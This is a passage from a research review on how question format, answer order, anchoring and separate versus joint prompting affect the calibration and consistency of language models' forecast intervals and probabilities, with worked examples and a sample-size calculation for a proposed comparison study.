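The format of the question can change whether people are underconfident or overconfident when they forecast a trending series. *On the Trend Recognition and Forecasting Ability of Professional Traders* describes an experiment in which students and trading-room staff from a large bank predicted trends. They were underconfident when they estimated probabilities and overconfident when they gave intervals. The same people did both tasks, so differences between people can't explain the change.

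The main results on FreeCiv, epidemics and measles include no comparison like this, because both studies used percentile lists throughout and never requested a range or two separate bounds for the same question. An upper percentile that is too low may therefore have nothing to do with the way of asking. The model may have lacked information about how fast civilizations grow, or it may have extended a trend too far or not far enough, and it would then make the same mistake in any format.

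One experiment in *Is Capability a Liability?* suggests that models overshoot even when they aren't asked for percentiles. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 only the numbers of a simulated series, had it continue them ten times, and treated the ten continuations as its forecast distribution. They tested two sizes of the model, each before and after chat training. For epidemics 210 days ahead, the chat version's error was at least ten times that of the version without chat training on 41% of the series for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one. This never happened on straight-line series without a drop. The larger chat model's average error was about 10¹⁶ even excluding the highest and lowest tenths of the errors, and only overshoots can produce errors that large. Percentile lists are therefore unlikely to be the cause of the overshooting, but a different format might still reduce it.

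Telling the model what the numbers represented had mixed effects. When the prompt named the country and the starting date, the correlation between capability and accuracy on COVID-19 went from −0.49 to +0.39. Naming the domain made no difference for hyperinflation, even though models asked directly about those episodes recognised the crisis in 46 of 48 cases. A vaguer reminder that the trend might or might not continue did not help with COVID-19 or hyperinflation.

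For measles, adding a sentence that said the series was about a communicable disease weakened the correlation at 20 weeks from −0.50 to −0.08. But when Lee and colleagues tested an explicit label on a smaller set of measles series, the share of outcomes above p75 rose from 85.5% without the label to 91.8% with it. Both changes could be explained if labels led models to drop their most extreme extrapolations and lower their upper percentiles in general, which would reduce the largest penalties but leave more outcomes above p75. The two tests used different labels and different sets of series, so this is only a possible explanation.

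Lee and colleagues also tested the effect of the number of questions in a prompt. Eight models answered yes-or-no questions about Micropolis, an open-source version of the city-building game SimCity. The models overestimated the probability of rare events by an average of 15 percentage points with one question per prompt and 7 points with 50. The sample answer in the instructions, 0.65, explains a little of this difference. GPT-5 Mini gave exactly 0.65 to 24.5% of the prompts with one question, but only 1.9% of those with two. Leaving out all answers of 0.65 reduced the average penalty for single questions from 0.241 to 0.208, still well above the 0.139 for pairs.

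Percentile lists did not benefit from grouping in the same way. In FreeCiv, the average error was 0.524 with one question per prompt and 0.648 with 13 to 20. The two runs were on different dates and partly on different servers, so grouping may not be the cause of the higher error. In Micropolis, the error was almost the same with four questions per prompt (0.058) as with 20 (0.055).

A longer introduction to the Micropolis prompt had a clearer effect. In it, Lee and colleagues told the models that intervals would score worse if they were too narrow or too wide, that the five values must not decrease, and that funding for the city's services would stay constant. The average error fell from 0.065 to 0.055. They added all of this at once, so the improvement may come from the warning about width or from the extra facts about the city.

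## How the first number in the answer affects the second

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and each token depends on the question and on everything already in the reply. When a model gives the lower bound first, as is usual, the upper bound can therefore depend on the lower bound, but not the other way around. Unlike a person, a model that replies with just two numbers can't go back and change the first one.

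### Two orders and two products

Because a model's answers vary, each pair of bounds has some probability of appearing. Call the lower bound L and the upper bound U. If the model writes the lower bound first, the probability of a particular pair is

P(L) × P(U given L)

If it writes the upper bound first, the probability is

P(U) × P(L given U)

These are probabilities that the model will write certain numbers, not probabilities of the outcome. For any single distribution over pairs, the two products are equal by the chain rule of probability. But asking for the lower bound first and asking for the upper bound first are different prompts, and training doesn't force the model to answer both from the same distribution. People also usually write the smaller number of a range first, so a model has probably been trained much less on choosing a lower bound to fit an upper one.

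Even simpler tests of order produce inconsistent results. Wagner, Slavutsky and Abend (2024), in *CONTESTS*, hid two neighbouring words in a text and calculated the probability of the pair twice, starting once with each word. The two results were inconsistent for every model they examined. The discrepancies were larger for models that write from left to right, and among those models they increased with model size.

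Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, trained 27 small GPT-2 models from scratch on neuroscience papers, each with the text running forwards, backwards or in scrambled order. They proved that a true probability distribution gives a text the same probability in any order. The forward and backward models came close to this, with a correlation above 0.99, but the forward models consistently gave the texts a higher probability, and the gap was wider for larger models. The models trained on scrambled text did much worse. *Reviving Any-Subset Autoregressive Models with Principled Parallel Sampling and Speculative Decoding* (2025) gives the general reason: the orders would agree after perfect training, but that would take infinite data and capacity.

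These results concern word probabilities, so they show that order can matter but not how much it affects forecasts. A model whose bounds for the silver deficit were already fixed at 90 and 150 would give the same two numbers in either order, even if its word probabilities were slightly inconsistent.

If a model works out both bounds in its reasoning before it answers, the final reply only copies them, so their order in the reply should make little difference. The first number in the reasoning may influence the bounds instead, and this number could be last year's value or a best guess rather than a bound. Without prior reasoning, the model has to commit to its numbers immediately. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) makes this point about prompts that demand the conclusion first, where the model writes its answer before the reasoning that would inform it.

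### A second bound that stays too close

Suppose a model's probability distribution for an outcome is normal, with mean 100 and standard deviation 10, and is correct. The equal-tailed 80% interval runs from 87.2 to 112.8, a width of 25.6. Now suppose the model always gets its first bound right but places the second only 20 away from it. The table compares the intervals that result from giving the lower bound first and the upper bound first with a third interval, also 20 wide, built outwards from the centre.

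| How the model builds the interval | Interval | Misses below | Misses above | Coverage | Expected interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound first | 87.2 to 107.2 | 10% | 23.6% | 66.4% | 38.6 |
| Upper bound first | 92.8 to 112.8 | 23.6% | 10% | 66.4% | 38.6 |
| From the centre | 90 to 110 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 68.3% | 36.7 |
| Correct interval | 87.2 to 112.8 | 10% | 10% | 80% | 35.1 |

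Coverage, width and the interval score are the same for both orders, as they were for Ana's and Ben's intervals. The difference appears only when misses below and above the interval are counted separately. A researcher who pooled answers from both orders would still overlook it, because she would find a miss rate of 16.8% on each side.

She can also detect the effect before any outcome is known. In this example, asking for the upper bound first raises both bounds by 5.6. If the model instead placed its second bound too far away, say at a distance of 30, asking for the upper bound first would lower both bounds by 4.4. So if the first bound is right, the direction of the shift shows whether the model places the second too close or too far away. An interval that is the same in both orders can still be too narrow, for example if the model works outwards from the centre.

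Averaging the intervals from the two orders gives 90 to 110, which is still too narrow. Taking only the first number from each order gives 87.2 to 112.8, which is the correct interval. This method is close to asking for each bound in a fresh context.

An error in the first bound can also cause an error in the second. Suppose the lower bound is 5 too low half the time and 5 too high the other half. If the upper bound stays at 112.8, coverage is 77.3%. If the model always puts the upper bound 25.6 above the lower one, the whole interval shifts by 5 and coverage falls to 74.5%, even though every interval has the right width.

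Most of the intervals described so far probably came from requests that asked for the numbers from low to high. Qin and Andriushchenko, for instance, asked for the lower bound, the median and the upper bound in that order. The upper percentiles in the FreeCiv and measles forecasts were too low. This could have happened because the models started with the lowest number and kept each later number too close to the one before, or because they underestimated growth. Reversing the order would help to separate the two explanations, since a model that underestimates growth should do so in either order.

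### Numbers planted in the question

Much of the research on how one number affects another in language models is about anchoring, where the researcher usually supplies the first number, called the anchor. The standard measure is the anchoring index, which divides the difference between the estimates by the difference between the anchors. An index of 0 means the anchor had no effect, and 1 means the estimates moved as far as the anchors did. In the classic experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people saw a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The estimates were 25% and 45%, respectively, so the index is 20/55, or 0.36.

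Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, tested eleven models in two ways. For 60 questions, they first asked whether the answer was higher or lower than some number, such as whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then asked for the answer itself. For another 40, they put an irrelevant statement before the question, for example that a slot machine had stopped on 114. They asked each question 100 times under each condition. These are the results for five of the models:

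| Model | Anchoring index, comparison questions | Comparison questions with clear anchoring | Irrelevant-number questions with clear anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 47.7% | 67.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.39 | 38.3% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 36.7% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.28 | 31.7% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 0.32 | 33.3% | 5.0% |

The two reasoning models had the lowest overall rates of anchoring but still showed it on about a third of the comparison questions. The index somewhat overstates the effect because Huang and colleagues ignored the index's sign, so an estimate that moved away from the anchor also counted as anchored. Giving the model another turn to improve its answer made anchoring more common in both smaller models they tried this on.

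Newer models seem less susceptible, at least on questions of fact. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested models on 50 factual questions, using the true answer multiplied by 1.5 as the high anchor and divided by 1.5 as the low one, so the high anchor was 2.25 times the low one. The prompt attributed each anchor to an unrelated random-number generator and asked whether the answer was higher or lower. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had small average indices (calculated on a logarithmic scale). The older and much smaller Qwen3-8B had an index of 0.95, meaning its estimates after the high anchor were typically about 2.15 times those after the low one. For gpt-oss-120b, the index was 0.04 and the difference about 3%.

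Applying the good results to forecasts is risky. In a preliminary round, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash could already answer enough of the questions that Jhang left anchoring out of their main tests. A model that can already answer a question doesn't need the anchor, but a forecast, such as next year's silver deficit, has no known answer. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Owusu and Feldman that models can resist anchors when they are confident, even if they are wrong, but remain susceptible when their confidence is low, even if they are right. A wide forecast interval indicates low confidence, so a model may be more easily anchored when making such a forecast than when answering Jhang's questions.

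The amount of anchoring also depends on the details of the experiment. In a pricing task with 20 runs per condition, *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* found an anchoring index of 13% for GPT-4o and 6% for GPT-4.5, while the other models gave the same price whatever the anchor. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) used 2,430 versions of an anchoring experiment, which differed in model, anchor size, presentation and other choices, to show how such choices can lead researchers to different conclusions. Timing can matter too. In *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" once often led Claude to drop its own recommendation for a price suggested earlier, even an implausible one, while ChatGPT revised its recommendations more cautiously.

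A number planted in the prompt can also have an effect that hardly depends on its value. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to grade 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave a previous score, which was in fact a random number below 4. This lowered the average grade for seven of the models, by 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.41 for GPT-4.1. Adding the score markedly changed the probabilities of the possible grades, but changing it from one low value to another had comparatively little effect on them. This pattern was clearest for GPT-4.1. The models may have treated any low score as a sign that someone had rejected the text. Neither step-by-step reasoning nor a warning to disregard the score reduced the total effect.

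When a model gives the lower bound first, the upper bound might depend on its value, or the model might just give the range a typical width once it has started one. To tell these apart, a researcher could write different lower bounds into the reply and let the model complete the interval. Comparing repeated answers isn't enough, because the two bounds will also move together if the model's reasoning was more optimistic in some answers than in others.

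A number that the model wrote itself may influence it more than one from the user. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that calibration improved by up to 26% when a model's answer was presented as the user's input before the model was asked how confident it was. If models are also more confident in their own bounds, experiments with planted numbers will underestimate how much the first bound affects the second. This is only an inference, because the study measured confidence in complete answers.

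### Hints in the form of an interval

Bahaj and colleagues added hints containing whole intervals, rather than single numbers, to the questions they gave GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini. Each hint was a phrase such as "I vaguely remember the answer is", followed by a randomly generated range. They call these hints misleading, but they generated the ranges around the correct answer. The table shows average coverage over the five stated levels.

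| Questions | Model | No hint | "I think" | "The textbook shows" | "I vaguely remember" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | GPT-3.5-turbo | 6.5% | 36.2% | 38.3% | 37.0% |
| Finance | GPT-4o-mini | 18.3% | 49.6% | 44.6% | 47.2% |
| Medicine | GPT-3.5-turbo | 48.3% | 58.1% | 57.6% | 56.9% |
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | 60.3% | 69.2% | 60.5% | 66.3% |
| General knowledge | GPT-3.5-turbo | 59.4% | 58.1% | 57.5% | 57.5% |
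| General knowledge | GPT-4o-mini | 68.0% | 68.8% | 63.7% | 65.6% |

On finance, where the models had little information, the hints raised coverage by 26 to 32 percentage points. The models clearly used the hints, but using a hint near the truth is sensible, so this isn't evidence of a bias. Bahaj and colleagues acknowledge that the hints artificially boosted the results, and they recommend placing hints as far from the correct answer as possible.

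The general knowledge questions show more clearly that hints can do harm. Coverage was lower with a hint than without one in five of six cases, so the models sometimes replaced a good interval with a worse one. GPT-4o-mini's coverage was lowest with the textbook hint on all three sets of questions, perhaps because it copied a range more closely, mistakes included, when the range came from a textbook. These results don't show how a lower bound affects an upper bound, because each hint supplied both.

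### The order of options in the prompt

Other research changes the order of what the model reads. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) put 32 invented cases to a model as yes-or-no questions, first with "yes" as option A and then with "yes" as option B. Reversing the options changed the answer in 18 to 28 of the 32 cases, depending on how the prompt presented the facts. A model that always chose the same letter would change its answer in all 32, so the letter seems to have mattered more than the question in many cases.

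The order of facts can also matter. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* cites 2024 work in which performance on reasoning problems dropped by more than 30% when the premises were not in the order the solution needed them.

Neither result shows that the order of bounds in a reply matters. When a model chooses between labelled options, both are in the prompt before it writes anything, and it may tend to pick a particular letter, whereas a request for an interval has no options to pick from. The results do suggest that a researcher testing the order of the reply should keep the question the same and change only the template for the answer. A prompt that asks for the upper bound first usually also mentions it first, so a difference between the two prompts could come from the order of the words in the question.

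### The order of the requested outputs

Changing the order in which a model writes its answer is closer to swapping two bounds. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) tested models on logic puzzles about a row of houses, each with several correct solutions. When the prompt told models to fill in the grid starting from the first house, 39% to 77% of their answers matched the solution predicted for that order, and 11% to 31% matched the one predicted for starting from the last house.

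A request for an 80% range also has many correct answers, so the order of the bounds could change which range a model gives without causing any error. More outcomes would still fall beyond one bound and fewer beyond the other, so an experiment on order should ask for p10 and p90 by name.

*Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models* (2026) reports a much larger improvement when a model trained to predict customers' behaviour was asked for a probability before it gave any verdict. The model's Brier score fell from 0.469 to 0.149. The first figure is worse than the 0.25 that a forecaster gets by always answering 50%. However, the change also seems to have replaced a probability taken from the model's internal scores with one written in the reply, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the order.

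Jhang's experiments show that asking for an additional number can change the others. Models gave several estimates for problems with a known correct probability, with or without a weight for each estimate. Asking for weights increased the average error by 2.75 percentage points. Replacing the weighted average with a plain average of the same estimates changed the error by only about 0.05 points, so the request for weights had made the estimates themselves worse. Adding a median to a request for two bounds could likewise change the bounds, for better or worse.

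Writing related numbers together can also make them more consistent. Jhang described a person and asked for the probability that one statement was true and the probability that both it and another statement were true. The second probability can't be higher than the first. When GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the probabilities in one reply instead of separately, the probability of the combined statement fell by 2.3 to 3.4 points relative to that of the single statement. But the prompt for the single reply showed all the statements at once, so the models may have noticed the constraint from the question rather than from their own earlier numbers.

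Jhang also ran a small pilot that changed only the direction of the list. GPT-4o-mini answered probability problems with either one estimate or several, without reasoning first. The errors are in percentage points.

| Requested output | Average error |
|---|---|
| One estimate | 10.9 |
| Five estimates in any order | 19.3 |
| One estimate, then five from low to high | 7.3 |
| One estimate, then five from high to low | 6.3 |

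Each figure comes from only four problems, so the one-point difference between rising and falling lists could easily be due to chance. The order effect in Soll and Klayman's second experiment similarly disappeared in their third. The difference between starting with a single estimate and listing five freely is larger. Qwen3-8B also did better with a single estimate and a rising list (14.8) than with a free list (18.3), but for this model even the free list was better than one estimate alone (29.9).

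The errors are for a probability, not for the bounds of an interval, so the pilot can't show whether the last number in a list stays too close to the first. Both ordered lists also came after a single estimate, which gave the model a centre to work from before it gave either bound.

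## Asking a language model for each bound on its own

A researcher who wants two separate bounds from a language model can ask for them in three ways:

- In one reply, she asks for both one-sided 90% bounds on the silver deficit at once.
- In two turns, she asks for the lower bound, waits for the answer and then asks for the upper bound in the same conversation.
- In two fresh contexts, she asks for each bound in a new call, so the model sees none of its earlier answers.

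Most experiments on people, including Soll and Klayman's, resemble asking a model for both bounds in a single reply. Teigen and Jørgensen's groups that gave only one bound each resemble asking for each bound in a fresh context. Asking in two turns falls in between, because the model can reason again before giving the upper bound, but the lower one is still in its context. Some systems also delete the model's earlier reasoning between turns, which leaves the lower bound in the context without the reasoning behind it.

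### Two searches, crossed bounds and mixed assumptions

Asking for each bound in a fresh context prevents the model from placing its second bound too close to its first. It might also lead the model to search for evidence separately for each bound, as Soll and Klayman proposed for people. A model with access to news might look for new mines when asked for the lower bound and for growing industrial demand when asked for the upper one. But it might instead recall the same facts in both calls, start from the same best guess and set both bounds too close to it.

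When a model gives each bound without seeing the other, the two can contradict each other, most obviously by crossing, where the lower bound is above the upper one. Suppose a model's p10 for the silver deficit averages 90 and its p90 averages 150, and each varies between calls with a standard deviation of 20. The gap between them averages 60 with a standard deviation of 28, so about 2% of pairs cross. For p25 and p75, averaging 105 and 135 with the same variation, about 14% would cross. Wide intervals rarely cross even when the answers vary this much, so a lack of crossed bounds is weak evidence that the two bounds describe the same distribution.

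The bounds can also rest on different assumptions. Suppose a large mine is equally likely to reopen or stay closed, and the deficit will be around 100 if it reopens and around 160 if it doesn't, with a standard deviation of 15 in either case. A forecaster who allows for both possibilities should give an 80% interval from 87 to 173. Now suppose a model considers only one scenario, picked at random, in each call.

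| Assumption for the lower bound | Assumption for the upper bound | Interval | Chance of containing the deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine reopens | Mine reopens | 81 to 119 | 40% |
| Mine stays closed | Mine stays closed | 141 to 179 | 40% |
| Mine reopens | Mine stays closed | 81 to 179 | 90% |
| Mine stays closed | Mine reopens | 141 to 119 | 0% |

When the model gives both bounds in one reply, it gives one of the first two intervals, so its coverage is 40%. When it gives each bound in a fresh context, all four pairs are equally likely and coverage averages 43%. Separating the bounds hardly helps here, because the model needs to consider both scenarios in each answer. But a researcher who gets the crossed pair can at least tell that something is wrong.

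Asking for each bound in a separate call could also produce incomplete intervals, because a model might give one bound but ask for clarification instead of giving the other. Hobor and colleagues asked for an estimate and both ends of a 95% interval in one prompt, and counted any reply without three usable numbers as invalid. Most of the invalid replies were requests for clarification or more information.

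### Related questions in separate chats and in one

No published study seems to have given language models the same forecasting questions in the range, two-bound and named-percentile formats. The available evidence is indirect and mostly concerns the probabilities of events. Asking for a bound is closely related to asking for a probability, since a researcher can fix either the probability or the value and ask for the other. But a model may handle the two requests differently, so applying these results to bounds is an inference.

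Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, compared separate chats with a single dialogue. They used questions about future political, economic and other events to build 30 scenarios, ten for each of three rules:

- The probabilities of outcomes that exclude each other and cover every possibility must add up to 100%.
- An event can't be more likely than another event that it implies. For example, a film can't be more likely to get a rating of at least 95% than a rating of at least 90%.
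- Two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability.

When the questions came in separate chats, the models broke the rules in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When the questions came in one dialogue, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke them in 10% of the scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one of the 30. These counts don't show how serious the contradictions were, because even giving 60% and 61% to the same event breaks the third rule.

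In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked each question in a separate query and used a higher threshold, counting a violation only if it was at least as bad as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. The table shows how often o1-mini, an early reasoning model, reached that threshold on questions from forecasting platforms and on questions based on news articles.

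| Rule | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 58% | 52% |
| A reworded question gets the same probability | 56% | 53% |
| An event is no more likely than one it implies | 27% | 18% |

The model did about as badly on reworded questions as on opposites, so its contradictions about complementary claims may come mostly from a general sensitivity to wording rather than a special difficulty with negation. The third rule is the closest to the rule that bounds must not cross. The model broke it less often, probably because small errors don't necessarily break it. For example, if the true probabilities are 30% and 60%, each answer can be off by ten points without breaking the rule.

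A model that considers several thresholds together rarely puts their probabilities in the wrong order. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) introduced Prophet Arena, a benchmark of prediction-market questions in which a model forecasts all the markets for an event from the same information. One event might include markets on whether bitcoin will end the year above $200,000 and above $220,000. Across 21 models, between 90.1% and 99.9% of pairs of neighbouring thresholds had probabilities in the right order.

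Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured how large the contradictions are. They showed 15 models the last 60 daily returns of a stock and divided the possible returns for the next day into four bins. They then asked for the probability that the return would fall in each of the 14 combinations of one to three bins, using a separate session for each question. If each answer can move by up to x percentage points, their measure is equivalent to the smallest x that allows the whole set to be made consistent. It averaged 0.2 points for GPT-OSS-120B and about 20 points for Mistral Small 3.2.

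With GPT-OSS-120B, they also tried putting several events in one query. Asking about an event together with its opposite reduced the contradictions, while pairing events with a looser logical connection increased them. Putting all 14 events in one query almost eliminated the contradictions, leaving about what rounding would produce. Across all five runs, 95% of the model's answers were identical, so chance variation was not the main cause of the contradictions between sessions.

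Andrews and Sarkar also found more contradictions when they added an irrelevant note to the prompt, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way", and fewer when they included the number of recent returns in each bin. Researchers who ask for two bounds in fresh contexts should therefore give the model exactly the same background both times, perhaps with a summary of the main figures.

These results favour asking for everything at once if the aim is consistency. But consistency is a much weaker requirement for two bounds than for 14 events. Once a model has given probabilities for the four bins, the probabilities of the other ten events follow by addition. Two bounds are consistent as long as the lower one doesn't exceed the upper one, and the interval between them can still be far too narrow.

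Making forecasts more consistent does not necessarily make them more accurate. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything would pass the test on opposites, because the two probabilities add up to 100%. Paleka and colleagues built a system that adjusted GPT-4o-mini's answers to related questions to make them more consistent. The adjusted answers fitted the rules used to build the system more closely, but they were not reliably more accurate. Jhang likewise found no confirmed gain in accuracy from asking for the probabilities of three exhaustive options in one reply instead of in separate calls.

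One comparison, in Lei and Cooper's *Elicitation Matters* (2026), used numerical values instead of probabilities. They gave GPT-4o two points on an unknown curve and some information about the curve's shape, then asked it to predict values at other locations, either one at a time or all in one reply. They collected 50 sets of answers for each condition. When the model gave all the values in one reply, later values depended on earlier ones, and the curves were more coherent but less faithful to the two given points. The separate answers still formed coherent curves, which Lei and Cooper attribute to a strong default expectation about the curve's shape.

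If forecasts behave the same way, bounds given in fresh contexts may be more consistent with each other than expected, because the same default expectation shapes both. That would also limit what a second search can add. When a model gives both bounds in a single reply, the upper bound may depend more on the lower bound than on the evidence. But predicting points on a curve differs from estimating the edges of a distribution, so this is only a reason to test the idea.

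### Asking for Yes and for No

Yang and colleagues tested whether a model's forecasts improve when they ask it separately for the probability of Yes and the probability of No, then average the first with 100% minus the second. The table compares this method with asking only for the probability of Yes, on 100 events. The calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. Lower is better for both measures.

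| Model | Brier score, Yes only | Brier score, both | Calibration error, Yes only | Calibration error, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 0.186 | 0.180 | 0.117 | 0.101 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.166 | 0.164 | 0.036 | 0.031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.173 | 0.165 | 0.046 | 0.028 |
| GPT-5 | 0.165 | 0.158 | 0.020 | 0.023 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.196 | 0.203 | 0.153 | 0.140 |

Accuracy improved for every model except Llama 4 Scout, and calibration improved for every model except GPT-5. All changes in the Brier score were smaller than 0.01, which is roughly one standard deviation according to Yang and colleagues.

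Some of the benefit may come simply from averaging two answers. Yang and colleagues also averaged the answers to four differently worded requests for the probability of Yes. Across the five models, the mean Brier score was 0.177 for the original question, 0.174 for the average of the Yes and No questions, and 0.173 for the average of the four wordings, so asking about No improved accuracy no more than rewording the question about Yes. Asking about No may have helped more with calibration, where the mean errors were 0.074, 0.065 and 0.072 respectively.

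Yang and colleagues take the better calibration as a sign that models tend to be overconfident that the answer is Yes. Averaging the answers from the two directions would remove this tendency if it applies to whichever outcome the question names. Suppose a model's unbiased estimate for Yes is 60%, but it adds five points to any outcome it is asked about. It answers 65% for Yes and 45% for No. Subtracting the second answer from 100% gives 55%, and the average of 65% and 55% is the original 60%.

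The lower and upper bounds are different quantities, so asking in two directions means asking for the same bound in two ways. A researcher could ask for a value that the silver deficit has a 90% chance of exceeding, and then for a value that it has a 10% chance of staying under. Both are the p10. If the word "exceeding" raises the model's answer and "staying under" lowers it by the same amount, averaging the two answers removes the error. Asking once for each bound can't remove the error this way, because raising the lower bound and lowering the upper one would make the interval too narrow.

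### A prompt that mentions Soll and Klayman

Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, compared 37 prompts with a plain request for a probability, using four models and 100 yes-or-no questions. They credit one prompt, "Uncertainty Quantification", partly to Soll and Klayman's article, but the study does not seem to have tested that article's idea on language models. The prompt tells the model to answer the question, give a prediction interval for its uncertainty and then settle on a single probability.

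This prompt lowered the Brier score by 0.006 in the main analysis, which was far from statistically significant. Schoenegger and colleagues tested whether thinking about an interval improves a different forecast, the final probability. They graded only that probability, so the result can't show whether the intervals were any good. The prompt also doesn't ask for each bound separately or state a confidence level for the interval.

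The study suggests that asking for extra numbers can reduce accuracy. The two prompts that clearly reduced it both required intermediate answers. One asked the model to start with a prior probability and update it after each piece of information, and the other asked it to propose and evaluate five candidate answers. Each raised the Brier score by about 0.03. All four models tested were older and lacked built-in reasoning, so newer models may be less affected.

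### A comparison that would settle the question

A direct test would put the same questions to the same model in five formats:

| Format | Request |
|---|---|
| Range | An 80% range with a 10% chance of a miss on each side |
| Two bounds in one reply | A one-sided 90% bound for each end |
| Two bounds in two turns | The same two bounds, one after the other |
| Two bounds in fresh contexts | The same two bounds, each in a new call |
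| Percentile list | p10, p25, p50, p75 and p90 |

All five formats ask for p10 and p90, so a perfectly coherent forecaster would give the same two numbers in each. In every format except fresh contexts, half the runs should ask for the lower number first and the other half for the higher. The researcher should report the results for the two orders separately.

Two calls also let a model reason for longer than one, so if a single reply may use 8,000 tokens of reasoning, each of the separate calls should get 4,000. Even this split is not perfectly fair, because the model has to work through the background twice, so a second run with 8,000 tokens per call would be useful. Every format should start with the same set of news articles. Letting the model search for itself should be a separate experiment, because one format might produce a better interval just because the model happened to find better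 articles.

The comparison would also test the memory and steering explanations of the gain from asking for each bound separately, because only the steering explanation predicts a gain in fresh contexts.

The researcher should count misses below and above separately, calculate the pinball loss for p10 and for p90, and keep crossed bounds in the results. Suppose a model gives a lower bound of 120 and an upper bound of 110, and the outcome is 115. The width is −10 and each bound misses by 5, with a penalty of 10 points per unit, so the interval score is 90. Swapping the two bounds would reduce the score to 10. At the 80% level, swapping crossed bounds always improves the score, so it makes sense in practical use, but in this test it would hide a fault of the format.

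The number of questions needed depends on how often two formats disagree. A question is discordant if one format's interval contains the outcome and the other's doesn't. Questions on which both succeed or both fail say nothing about which format has the higher coverage. Suppose 20% of questions are discordant and the true difference in coverage is 8 percentage points. Then one format succeeds alone on 14% of the questions and the other on 6%. If D is the share of discordant questions and d is the difference, the number of questions needed is about

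n = [1.96 × √D + 0.84 × √(D − d²)]² / d²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real). With D = 0.20 and d = 0.08, the two terms in the brackets are 0.877 and 0.370. The square of their sum is 1.555, and dividing that by d², which is 0.0064, gives 243 questions. We would expect one format to succeed alone on about 34 of them and the other on about 15.

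The 20% share of discordant questions is an assumption, and in Haran and colleagues' Pittsburgh experiment the share was 25%. If it were 30%, the test would need 366 questions. Detecting a difference of 4 points with 20% discordant would take 979 questions, about the size of QuantSightBench. Comparing each of the other four formats with the range also requires four tests, any of which could produce a false positive. Dividing the 5% significance level by four to allow for this raises the number of questions needed from 243 to about 346.

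The formula relies on a normal approximation, which is justified by the central limit theorem (CLT). *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against such approximations with fewer than a few hundred questions. An exact test, which treats each discordant question as a coin toss, avoids the approximation but usually needs somewhat more questions. Ten related questions, such as ten about metal prices in the same month, also provide less information than ten independent ones.

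Testing each bound separately takes even more questions, because misses on one side are rarer than misses overall. If the outcome lies above the upper bound 4 percentage points more often with one format than with another, and lies above only one of the two upper bounds on 10% of questions, the same formula gives 489 questions.

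## Repeated answers, internal probabilities and corrections from past errors

With any question format, researchers can replace or adjust the bounds that a model states. They can ask for one number many times and use the spread of the answers, or they can read the model's internal probabilities. Both methods recover the model's own distribution, which may be wrong. Researchers can also compare past intervals with their outcomes and use the errors to adjust new intervals, which adds information that the model may not have.

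### Sampled answers and stated distributions

A researcher might build an 80% interval by asking a model for the silver deficit 100 times in fresh contexts and taking the 10th and 90th percentiles of its answers. This works only if the frequency of each answer roughly matches the probability the model assigns to it. A prompt that asks for a best estimate doesn't call for answers that vary in this way. The model might be very uncertain and still answer 120 every time, which would give an interval of zero width.

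Asking for a random draw instead of a best estimate doesn't solve the problem. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) described a distribution to a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and asked the model to draw from it. For five common families of distributions, the model could name the right family and parameters 90% to 100% of the time, but its draws were far from the distribution it had named. For a coin with a 0.5% chance of heads, it gave heads a probability of 67.8%. Larger models did no better, and the best change to the prompt or the sampling settings removed only 19% of the error. Training the small model on the task lowered the probability of heads to 4.1%.

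*BehaviorBench* (2026) reports a similar result. It compares two ways of predicting how a human population will respond. One asks a model for the whole distribution at once, and the other has the model answer many times as an individual and counts the answers. Across nine tasks, the stated distributions tended to be more accurate.

Neither study involved forecasts. Arabi and colleagues supplied the distribution in the prompt, and playing many different people differs from forecasting one quantity many times. Still, the results give reason to doubt that the spread of a model's answers reflects its uncertainty more faithfully than the interval it states.

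### Token probabilities in FermiEval

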